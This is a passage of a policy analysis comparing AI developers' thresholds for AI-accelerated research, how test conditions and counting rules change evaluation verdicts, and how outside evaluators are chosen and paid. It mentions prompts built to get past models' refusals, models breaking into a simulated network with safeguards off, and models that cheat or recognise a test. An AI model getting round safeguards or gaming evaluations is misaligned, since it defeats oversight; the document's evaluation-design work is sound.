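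Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure more similar things, but Anthropic made a forecast while Google DeepMind reported what had already happened. If Anthropic removed the words "or expect" from its policy, its stated reasons would no longer be enough to declare the threshold met. The definitions could therefore explain the whole difference between the two verdicts. The models may also differ, since METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. No common test measures how large that difference is.

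The word "expect" is especially hard to apply because Anthropic's policy gives no date. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which could set its own research questions, by March 2028. If OpenAI expects to succeed and to double its rate of progress as a result, it might already meet Anthropic's threshold, while a company with identical models and more cautious forecasters would not.

The companies also require different levels of proof that AI caused the speed-up. Anthropic asks only whether this is plausible. Google DeepMind's threshold requires that AI has actually led to faster progress, and in October the company attributed Argon's high score to computing power and investment. Yet in November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Under Anthropic's rule,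 that remark might be enough to establish AI as the cause.

The definitions probably explain most of the difference between the verdicts, so the verdicts are a poor guide to whether the three companies are progressing at the same speed. Judgement within each company adds uncertainty. In February, before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic admitted that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

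### A threshold that all three could apply

The same evidence would lead all three companies to the same answer only if a standard specified what they measure, what they compare it with, and how far ahead they forecast. Such a standard could read as follows.

1. The hazard is that AI speeds up AI research until dangerous capabilities appear faster than developers and outside evaluators can test for them.

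2. A developer crosses the threshold if, within six months, its best model, released or not, gains at least twice as much on a common set of tests as leading models gained in an average six months of 2023 and 2024. It also crosses if its own forecasts make this more likely than not within the next six months.

3. The evidence consists of the test scores, the developer's internal forecasts, and its records of computing power and staff. The extra gain counts as the work of AI, except for any part that the developer can show came from faster growth in computing power or staff.

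4. A developer that crosses the threshold gives an outside reviewer an unredacted risk analysis within 30 days, meets a common level of security against theft of the model, and starts no larger training run until the reviewer has replied.

The baseline is the same for everyone because basing it on each company's own past would give faster companies a higher threshold. A company that normally improves ninefold a year would cross its threshold at 81-fold, while one that normally improves fourfold would cross at 16-fold. The faster company could reach 60-fold and stay under its threshold, even though new dangers would be arriving much sooner there. A threshold of twice the baseline speed is more cautious than OpenAI's five times. Six months at double speed bring a year's worth of normal progress, while six months at five times the speed bring two and a half years' worth.

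The invented reference cases below show where the line falls. They assume that leading models gained an average of 5 points every six months during the baseline period.

| Case | Gain in six months | Part due to extra computing power or staff | Speed compared with baseline | Chance of reaching double speed in the next six months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | 1.5 points | 10.5 ÷ 5 = 2.1 | Not needed | Crossed |
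| B | 12 points | 3 points | 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 | 40% | Not crossed |
| C | 9 points | 1 point | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 | 60% | Crossed |
| D | 9 points | 1 point | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 | 30% | Not crossed |

In case B, AI might write almost all the company's code, but a new data centre accounts for enough of the gain to keep the company below the threshold. In case D, the company might confidently expect to automate its research within two years, but not within six months. A working standard would need to replace these with real cases from several companies, with the assessors' reasons attached, as Sadler recommended for essays.

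Under this rule, Google DeepMind's steady index suggests that the company had not crossed the threshold by October, unless its internal forecasts showed otherwise. Anthropic would have to give a date and a probability for what it expects. OpenAI would have to report how fast its models were improving as well as how many research tasks they could do.

The draft is weakest on how to establish what caused a speed-up. No company can run the same year both with and without AI help, so each could choose an estimate that suits it. The draft makes the developer prove any explanation other than AI, which is stricter than Google DeepMind's rule and gives companies a reason to keep good records. An alternative is to ignore the cause, since capabilities that arrive twice as fast put the same strain on safety testing whatever sped them up. But a company could then cross the threshold just by buying more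 computers, and the standard would no longer single out speed-ups caused by AI, which matter because they may lead to further speed-ups.

The online essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a simpler test. Developers would halt when an independent body found that a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This would treat every company alike and avoid arguments about causes. But it would not measure whether research is speeding up, and Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI can do a large share of the coding without significantly changing the pace of research.

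### The case against a common standard

A common standard could make the most careful companies less ambitious. Competitors who negotiate a standard will tend to settle on terms they can all already accept, and a company that meets those terms then has less reason to do more. Bloxham and Price noticed a similar tendency in university committees, which reached agreement by choosing abstract wording.

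Companies could also end up measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI has replaced two older tests of AI research ability. Models were nearing the top score on one, and some problems in the other turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. If a common standard had named those tests, every developer might still be reporting scores that meant very little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of developers against their own policies, the law and industry best practices. They too worry that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

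A common standard can set a minimum without limiting ambition. Anthropic could keep its broader rule about expected progress, and any company could promise to stop earlier, as long as each also published its verdict under the common rule. Companies have also lowered their ambitions without a common standard. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A minimum that also bound its rivals would weaken its reason for promising less.

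Both companies say they want a standard of this kind. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough, and warns that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. OpenAI has promised to develop standards with other companies, with or without government support, and to push for internationally compatible ways of measuring capabilities. Neither statement commits the company to a particular threshold, and a minimum standard that every company already meets would not change what any of them does.

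Individual tests may turn out to measure the wrong thing, which is a good reason to keep them out of the standard's main text, where they would be hard to replace. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics instead of accepting a company's choices. But if two auditors chose different tests for two developers, the results might not be comparable. To avoid this, an auditor who wants to use a new test can first check that it puts the agreed reference cases on the right sides of the threshold.

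## Fixing the conditions under which a model is tested

Two evaluators can use the same test and threshold and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they allow different numbers of attempts or leave different safeguards on. Their verdicts are comparable only if evaluators fix these conditions in the test protocol, or at least record them.

### Conditions that change a score

Developers keep training a model after naming it, so the name alone does not identify which version evaluators tested. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Some of the improvement may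 be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

The same version of a model can also perform differently depending on who hosts it. Some hosts store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and some limit how much text it can take in at once. In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the EU published a guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. They warn that the same underlying model can have "materially different capabilities" from one host to another. They also note that answers vary from run to run even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

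Safeguards can change a score more than any other test condition. OpenAI tests its models with prompts designed to get round their refusals to help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. Evaluators who leave the safeguards on therefore test the model and its protections together. This is the right way to test what the public can do with the model, but it gives little evidence of what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way past its refusals.

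Tools matter because a model that can run code and search the web can do more than one that can only write. But a model with web access may also look up the test answers. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that US officials consider internet access an especially important choice for this reason.

More computing power usually helps too. Evaluators often measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute plotted progress through its 32-step attack against the number of tokens each model had used. It ran Mythos Preview ten times with up to 100 million tokens, but ran some older models fifteen times with up to 10 million and five times with up to 100 million. A comparison at 100 million tokens therefore relies on half as many runs for those older models. The institute also states the token limit when it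 summarises trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit".

Princeton researchers ran 14 models through more than 500 tests. They report in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, often cope with technical faults but fail when someone rephrases the instructions.

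Finally, a person or a program has to mark the answers. A simple text match will miss correct answers that are worded differently from the answer key, so evaluators often use another AI model as the grader, but it also makes mistakes. Answer keys can be wrong as well. The Princeton researchers found that marking errors in a customer service test made some agents look overconfident when they had solved the task.

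### How attempts alone can change a verdict

Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of solving any test task on each attempt, and the developer's threshold is 50% of tasks solved. If evaluators allow one attempt, the model solves about 20% and stays below the threshold. If they allow ten and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model fails a task only if all ten attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11. The model then solves about 89% of the tasks and crosses the threshold. In general, a model with a chance p of success on each of k independent attempts solves about 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> of the tasks.

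| Rule for counting a task as solved | Expected score | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 20% | Below |
| At least one of three succeeds | 49% | Below |
| At least one of four succeeds | 59% | Crossed |
| At least one of ten succeeds | 89% | Crossed |
| More than half of ten succeed | 0.6% | Below |

The last two rows could come from the same ten attempts, so after the test an evaluator could move the score from 89% to under 1% just by counting the attempts differently.

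The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for the model and that each attempt is independent, but real tasks vary in difficulty. A model that always solved the same fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest would score 20% however many attempts it had. A model with a 0.4 chance of solving each task in one half of the set and no chance on the other half would also score 20% with one attempt, but 49.7% with ten, just below the threshold. Converting a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score therefore requires results for each task. The Princeton researchers make a similar point about reliability, noting that two models with the same accuracy may fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other unpredictably.

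The right counting rule depends on the hazard. A hacker can try an attack many times and will know when it works, so one success in ten is dangerous. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right, which would make a single right answer much less useful. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, uses two rules in one summary. Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests, and on another it solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) "at least once". A reader who compared the two percentages would be comparing counting rules as well as tests.

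### Identical conditions or equal effort

The network divides comparability into marking and elicitation, which is how evaluators get a model to produce outputs. Evaluators should always mark outputs with the same criteria, rubric and graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the marking. They can vary the elicitation to suit the purpose of the test. They should give every model the same prompt if they want to compare responses to that prompt, but they may need to give each model a prompt that suits it to find out what it can do. The institutes had already agreed on the general idea in 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should test either the best a model can do or how it performs in expected use, depending on their objective, and should report what elicitation they did.

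This leaves evaluators with a choice between giving every model identical conditions and putting equal effort into each.

Identical conditions make a test easier to check, because another evaluator can repeat it, and they leave developers little to argue about beforehand. If the conditions stay fixed over time, evaluators can also see whether a new model does better than an old one. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen this approach for its AITE testing programme, which scores every model by the same metrics on data that no developer can train on. But a shared prompt may suit one company's models better than another's, often because the evaluator wrote it while working with the first company's models.

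Spending equal effort on improving the prompts and tools for each model comes closer to what a determined attacker would do than testing every model with the same prompt. Suppose a model must score below 50% to pass a safety test, and models A and B score 35% and 52% with a common prompt. Evaluators then spend 40 hours improving the prompts and tools for each model, after which A scores 55% and B scores 56%. With the common prompt, A passes and B fails, although both would be about equally useful to an attacker with a week to spare.

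Effort is hard to measure, though. Forty hours by an engineer who helped build the model will usually achieve more than forty hours by an outsider. Developers also have a reason to stop early, because they want low scores on dangerous capabilities. A university can simply give everyone the same paper and the same three hours because students supply the effort themselves, whereas the evaluator supplies much of the effort in a test of an AI model.

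Evaluators should judge dangerous capabilities on results obtained with equal elicitation effort for each model, because the thresholds concern what a model can do when skilled people use it. They should also run the test once under identical conditions, which takes little extra work by comparison and can help them notice weak elicitation. If tuning raises most companies' scores by 20 points and one company's by only 2, someone should check how hard that company tried. The case for identical conditions is stronger in tests of tendency, because an evaluator who keeps rewriting the prompt until the model misbehaves learns little about how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

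An equal-effort protocol must define equal effort before testing starts. It could give each model the same number of staff hours and the same token budget, and let evaluators stop early only after several changes in a row have brought no improvement. An outside evaluator could approve the protocol before testing starts, so that nobody could choose the number of attempts after seeing the scores.

### Tuning without cheating

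Evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well can end up with prompts that work only on the tasks used for tuning. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups. Evaluators explore how the model behaves on two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on roughly 70–80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. They should also record every change and its effect.

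This advice is sound for large tests, but it would leave small ones with too few tasks for a precise final score. OpenAI's test of whether a model can find real bugs in its experiments has 41 problems, so the final group would contain only about 8 to 12. Even with 22 tasks, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 69%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. Developers with small tests would do better to tune on separate practice tasks of the same kind and keep the whole test for the final score.

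The network's guide also leaves out many of the tests that matter most for safety. It covers only automated tests of capability, in which software or another model marks the answers. It excludes tests of safeguards, tendencies and agents, as well as expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps people. The network thinks many of the guide's practices apply to tests of agents too, and its members plan to turn to agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

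### What NIST adds

The network built on an earlier American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it as a draft in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft offers voluntary advice on three stages: choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The third stage is the main thing it covers that the network's guide does not, because the network deliberately left out the interpretation of results.

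At that stage, NIST asks evaluators to report how uncertain a score is and to limit their claims to what the test supports. The Princeton researchers quote the draft's distinction between two sources of uncertainty. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions might have produced a different score. Running a 20-task test a hundred times reduces the uncertainty from varying answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

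The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a member of the network, gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would be expected to score between 74% and 89% on similar sets of questions. A competitor that gets 87 may therefore be no better, and the first model may not be above a threshold of 80%.

NIST's draft lets evaluators adjust the number of trials to balance cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers think repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own work. They are right about agents, which often succeed on one run and fail on the next. For a multiple-choice test with thousands of questions, the money would usually be better spent on more questions.

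### When several institutes tested one model

In the network's first joint testing exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made free to download. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented things that were not in a text it was given. The institutes reported that small differences in method and in how evaluators optimised the model could affect the results.

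These were fairly simple tests, and the institutes were trying to work together. Competing developers who run complicated tests separately should expect larger discrepancies. In a third exercise in 2025, members tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They focused on problems of method instead of comparing the models' scores, which was sensible because agent tests have many more settings.

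### Reading the Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no weaknesses planted for models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

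Three of the test's conditions rule out the conclusion that anyone with an OpenAI account can now break into a well-defended company.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with safeguards off, and states that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter protections. The results are therefore good evidence of the model's capability and support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, but they do not measure what an ordinary user could do.

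The network had automated security controls, but no team watched for intruders or responded to them. The AI Security Institute's earlier networks had no such team either, and the institute acknowledged that they also lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a real security team some time to notice it, but the test cannot show whether a team would have done so.

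An error in the setup also gave the models more access than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no passwords or other credentials, but could reach internal systems like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result shows that the models can take over a network from a foothold, but not how often they could have gained one. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

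Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because better elicitation might improve them. Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't prove that it lacks the ability.

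The number of runs also affects the headlines. Several reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's best run of 12, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians were 15.4 hours and $168. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but this leaves some doubt about its reliability, because a model with an 80% success rate would do the same about 7% of the time.

The setup error matters most for comparing developers. All the models tested so far came from OpenAI, and the institute plans to try other companies' models on Zero Energy. If it corrects the error first and an Anthropic model then fails, the cause could be either the model or the harder start. To find out which, the institute would have to rerun Astra on the corrected network or keep a copy of the faulty one.

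### What to record

Most of these problems would be manageable if every report gave the same details about its test conditions. The network's members see the value of templates but could not agree in 2025 on how flexible they should be. A short compulsory list with room for additions would be a reasonable compromise. The Canadian institute already proposes a minimum that includes the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It accepts that evaluators should share some information, such as dangerous questions and successful ways round safeguards, only with trusted bodies.

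The list below combines the Canadian institute's proposals with the settings the network asks evaluators to document. It also includes starting access, defences and setup errors, which readers needed to understand the Zero Energy result.

1. The exact model version, the dates of the test, who hosted the model and any known changes the host made to it.
2. Which safeguards were on, including refusal training, filters and monitoring, and any methods evaluators used to get round them.
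3. The tools and software around the model, and whether it had internet access.
4. The model's starting information, credentials and access, and any defences or people working against it.
5. The number of attempts at each task, and the rule for combining them into a score.
6. The limits on tokens, time and money, the model's reasoning and randomness settings, and the rule for stopping.
7. The prompts, the hours and skills that went into tuning them, the changes evaluators tried, and whether they tuned on any of the tasks in the final score.
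8. The scoring rubric, the grader and its version, how refusals counted, and how many of the grader's marks people checked.
9. The number of tasks and complete runs, the results for each task, and the range of uncertainty around the total.
10. Setup errors, abandoned runs, and any signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

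## Choosing and paying outside evaluators

A developer that accepts a common threshold and test protocol can still influence the result by choosing who applies them. Some evaluators are stricter than others, and some rely on developers for money or future work. How much this distorts results depends on who appoints and pays the evaluator, how long the appointment lasts, and which ties to developers disqualify a candidate.

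### How universities appoint their examiners

A British university appoints its own external examiners and pays their fees. QAA's *Chapter B7*, the part of the national code that followed the Finch review of 2011, set the same appointment criteria for every university. An appointment normally lasted four years, with a fifth only in exceptional cases, and an examiner could not return for at least five years afterwards. Examiners normally held no more than two posts at a time.

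The criteria for outside examiners ruled out current employees and governors of the university. Former staff and students had to wait five years, and until any students they had taught there had finished the course. Nobody could examine a course if they had a close personal, professional or contractual relationship with someone involved in it, or had recently done substantial research with its staff. Two departments in related subjects could not examine each other's courses. An examiner's colleague could not take over the post, and a university could not appoint two examiners from the same outside department.

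The table pairs the main rules with the risks they seem meant to reduce.

| Rule | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year term, then a gap of at least five years | The examiner is lenient in the hope of renewal, or grows too close to the staff | The university also chooses the next examiner |
| No more than two posts at once | The examiner is overstretched or comes to rely on the fees | The examiner sees few other universities |
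| No reciprocal examining | Two departments go easy on each other | Favours can travel through a third department |
| Five-year gap for former staff and students | The examiner is loyal to old colleagues | The examiner hopes for a job there later |
| No close relationships with people on the course | Friendship or joint work affects judgement | Looser acquaintance is common in a small subject |
| No successor from the examiner's own department | One department's habits shape the marking for eight years | The next department may have similar habits |

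The largest remaining risk is that the university chooses its own examiner. This matters even when the university acts in good faith, because a department will usually invite someone whose judgement it respects, and people tend to respect judgement that resembles their own. The Academy's 2015 finding that universities picked examiners from institutions like themselves fits this explanation. The code forbade universities to dismiss an examiner for raising well-founded concerns, but they could still appoint a milder one when the term ended.

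The small fee helps protect the examiner's independence, because an examiner has a salary from another university and would lose very little by writing an unwelcome report. But a small fee also buys little of the examiner's time, and the reviews of 2015 and 2022 both criticised the pay.

In very small or specialist subjects, where nearly everyone knows everyone else, universities could make exceptions to the criteria. A senior person or committee had to approve and report each exception, so that the university could see how often it made them.

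### What evaluators promise

AI developers choose their own evaluators too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. This makes METR an embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access inside a developer's operations. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that the evaluator holds no equity in the company it evaluates.

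Evaluators have also written their own terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that includes METR and SecureBio, published a standard called AEF-1. According to its *Governance*, Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 forbids the developer to exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts, such as financial dependence on the developer or staff who also work for it. The British criteria disqualify people for most serious ties, whereas AEF-1 mainly requires evaluators to disclose them.

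Disclosure only helps if the questions are broad enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the AEF-1 question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "No" to the AEF-1 question. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

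Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 does not explicitly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an investor with a rival product could gain from a harsh evaluation. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

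SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no funding for others, and it states in each public report which it did. It never accepts money that depends on the results. These rules are clear, but a reader who learns that a developer paid for a report still cannot tell whether the payment influenced it. Disclosing the payment as a share of SecureBio's income would be more informative.

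The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, calls for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers, and for no developer to own or govern them. It also calls for each developer to admit several evaluators, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The letter does not define "significant", but the condition on other business could be hard for large consulting firms to meet, since many of them use or resell AI products. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several other signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit if developers accepted the letter's terms.

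Curi reported that Elon Musk had proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. This arrangement would fail both the letter's conditions and the British criteria. Universities ban reciprocal reviews because each side has a reason to be lenient if it expects leniency in return. Competing developers would also be tempted to find fault with a rival's product.

### The EU's scoring system

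A code of practice that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act requires signatories to use independent external evaluators, at least if they can find qualified ones. The EU's AI Office therefore has to decide who counts as qualified and independent.

According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field of risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. In July 2026, the Commission's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on both requirements. The experts were broadly positive but suggested clarifying how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office may still change its proposal.

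An independence score can reflect whether an evaluator earns 5% or 60% of its income from a developer, which a simple declaration of funding does not. But if this score is added to one for expertise, an expert evaluator with close ties to the developer could outrank a slightly less expert one with none. Requiring a minimum score for each would avoid this.

However, strict requirements could backfire if very few evaluators qualified, because a developer might say that it had looked for one and found nobody available. The Office could prevent this by publishing a list of qualified evaluators who are available.

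Developers would still choose their evaluators under the scoring system. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the system concerns evaluators whom developers engage. The Commission can separately appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the workshop did not cover the requirements for them.

### The dispute over METR

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Its independence has become a political question, partly because developers often name it as a suitable evaluator.

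METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations by individuals, foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it use their models without charge.

Critics point to personal ties between evaluators and AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR took part in that investigation. A former Anthropic employee has joined METR's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shared a research centre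 with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

The criticisms about money are less direct. Gyges says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that the programme was funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits having no proof. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sees the same pattern across the Forum's members, where wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

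METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to testing their models. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it asks staff whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

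The critics have shown that the ties exist, but the ties alone do not show that METR softened a verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check whether the report's conclusions were too lenient.

Both sides should distinguish more clearly between the free tokens METR uses to test a developer's model and those it uses for its own research and engineering. A university does not charge its external examiner for reading students' scripts, and a developer that lets METR test a model for free is doing much the same. METR would otherwise have to pay for the tokens it uses in its own work or go without, so these are closer to a donation, and METR could publish their approximate value.

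Such ties are common because the field is small, but that is a weaker reason for letting someone with close ties lead an evaluation. Universities faced the same problem in small subjects and required someone senior to approve each case as an exception, though they had many more examiners to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the most advanced models at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. A five-year gap would exclude anyone who has worked for a developer since December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and therefore most people who have helped build a modern chatbot.

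Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which recent employees could work on narrow technical parts of an audit, while someone without a direct financial stake in the company leads it and signs the findings. An evaluator could also bar anyone from leading an assessment of a company where their spouse or close friend holds a senior post. This rule would be awkward but possible for METR, which has about 35 people according to Gyges.

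### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, a practice that Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour among other things, generally asks for a fair market price because it thinks a healthy field should pay its evaluators properly. It refuses payments that depend on the outcome, accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the work.

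These rules prevent crude forms of influence, but the fear of losing a major client can still influence an evaluator. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Other fields treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need seven of them to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lists seven companies as examples of leading developers. An evaluator could therefore stay below 15% by earning equal fees from all seven, but would need other customers to stay below 10%.

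Donations let evaluators avoid these contracts, but much of the money available for AI safety comes from people who made it in AI. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It had no revenue from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. The donors could not control its findings, and it promises to disclose such funding when it evaluates their companies. Even so, an evaluator that gets nearly a third of its income from one company's staff would have good reason to worry about offending them. METR refuses such gifts, which is the better rule, though a newer organisation may find it harder to turn the money down.

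Evaluators funded by government don't depend on developers or their staff for money. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than any of the nonprofits they describe. But ministers can cut the budget, and a government that wants its own country's AI companies to succeed has a stake in their results. A government evaluator also needs the developer's cooperation wherever testing is voluntary.

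With a pooled fund, developers would not pay their own evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That is roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period so that they did not grow too close to one company.

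Their plan relies on voluntary contributions from developers, at least at first, and a developer that disliked its evaluator could threaten to leave. A levy would make contributions compulsory and give evaluators a steadier income, but a government would probably have to pass a law to impose it, and the companies would press for a say in how the fund spent their money. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they have little claims history to use in pricing an AI catastrophe.

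Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these models because there is little evidence on how well they work. A levy run independently of the developers has the strongest case in principle, and a pooled fund is the nearest substitute where no law imposes a levy. Both are valuable mainly because they let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. If the fund paid but the developer chose, evaluators would still have to please developers to get work.

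Fixed terms would help under any of these arrangements. An external examiner cannot serve two terms in a row, so being lenient cannot win them a second one. An AI evaluator usually hopes to test the developer's next model too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage it from publishing findings that would make it lose access. A two-year term that the developer could neither cut short nor renew would remove most of this pressure. At the rate Anthropic released models in 2026, the evaluator would still test at least eight models in that time.

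### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

Even if every evaluator were honest, developers could lower the standard by choosing among them. Suppose five evaluators score models identically but disagree about how high a score is too dangerous, so that they fail a model at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 points respectively. A model that scored 57 would pass only with the fifth, so it would have a one in five chance of passing if someone else picked the evaluator at random. A developer that could choose, and knew from published reports which evaluators were strict, would hire the fifth and pass. Its threshold would be 60, although the average among evaluators is 50.

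Over time, the pool of evaluators would change. If the two strictest won no contracts and closed, the average threshold among the rest would rise to 55, even though none of them had changed their own. New evaluators would then learn the job from the more lenient ones who remained.

A developer can also benefit from hiring several evaluators without knowing which are lenient. If evaluators disagreed enough that a borderline model had a 30% chance of passing with any one of them, a developer that hired three and published only the most favourable report could show a pass about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), assuming the evaluators' errors were independent. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because developers do not always disclose who tested their models.

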